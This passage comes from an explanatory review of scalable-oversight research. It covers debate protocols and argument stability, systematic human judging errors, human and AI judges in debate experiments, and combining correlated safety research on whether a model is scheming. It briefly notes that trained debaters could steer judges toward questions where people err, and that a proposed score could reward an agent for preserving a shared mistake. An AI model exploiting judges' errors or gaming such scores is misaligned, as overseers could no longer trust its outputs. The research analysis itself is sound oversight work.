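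Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater can find it. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points, and Alice earns little. Bob also reports a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, so he can assign zero probability to all ten being true even though each is 90% likely. In the coin example, this would be enough to distinguish the three cases.

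This takes too much computation for large groups of subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and 1,000 subclaims have about 10³⁰¹. In the proof, the limit on Bob's computation grows in proportion to q · 2^(3q) for q subclaims, so going from three subclaims to ten multiplies the limit by about seven million.

An honest Alice is guaranteed to win only if the argument is stable. Suppose each subanswer differs from the truth with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however those errors are related:

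P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Overturning the majority would mean overturning a quarter of those positive studies, so ρ is 4. A conclusion that needs all of 1,000 statements to be true is far less stable. If each is false with a probability of 0.1%, exactly one of them could always be false, so ρ is 1,000. Repeatedly splitting the statements in half reduces ρ to 2 at each step but takes ten steps. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice is then 1/2¹¹, about one two-thousandth, which is a very weak training signal.

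The literal reading of Prior(Z) is therefore poorly suited to this kind of debate. People could more safely judge whether most of Z is true, but Bayes' rule requires a different probability. The protocol leans toward rejecting unstable arguments, so it might reject a good Z but shouldn't reward a bad one on average. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from defining stability by conditional probabilities instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own.

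*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, with guarantees that hold in the worst case and not just on average. It also proves that the protocol is instance-optimal, which roughly means that no other protocol could do substantially better on a given problem without further assumptions about the structure of human judgments. For a Z made of heavily dependent claims, progress may therefore depend on finding out how people's judgments are structured.

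### When people make the same mistake repeatedly

All these protocols ultimately rely on human answers. Irving describes debate and amplification as shortcuts through an enormous computation built from human judgments. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may give a bad result, and a perfect shortcut would reach the same result faster.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. The debater who attacks a claim may replace the human answers to any set of questions up to that share. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only with an argument that survives every such replacement.

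The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. This is another distribution shift, in the questions the human judge receives. The search for Z creates a similar risk, since an error rate measured on ordinary guidebooks may not hold for the texts the search produces. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Irving suggested giving some questions to larger teams of experts with more time, or raising ε until the system stopped making progress and then lowering it slightly. The second method would show how cautious developers could be while the system still made progress, which may be less cautious than they need to be.

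*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Developers have to supply both rates for each application. They could measure the rates for a routine check on examples with known answers, but they may have no such examples for judging the plausibility of an unfamiliar Z.

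Experiments with human judges give some encouragement but also reasons for caution. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding. They report that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The people choosing between the husky guidebooks have the same advantage, since they already know what dogs are.

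*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human and AI judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries. People benefited from debate in a way that weaker models did not, though results varied among the AI judges. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant at the 5% level. A model that stands in for people during the search for Z might therefore react differently than they would to the same arguments, even if it predicted their unaided judgments well.

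The problem of dependent claims also arises outside learning the prior. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that produce a large body of safety research, which someone must combine into one estimate of whether the next model is safe. Ten papers might each support the conclusion that the model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, there could be a 10% chance that all ten papers fail together. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of all ten failing would be one in ten billion. As with the coins, a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues conclude that existing oversight methods can't recombine these uncertain, correlated judgments.

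*Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes an experiment that closely resembles the search for Z. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new results, and would be scored on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from those results alone. People would then have far less to check and fewer dependencies to consider. But because the score depends only on predicting the original conclusions, it would reward an agent for preserving a mistake that all the original papers shared.
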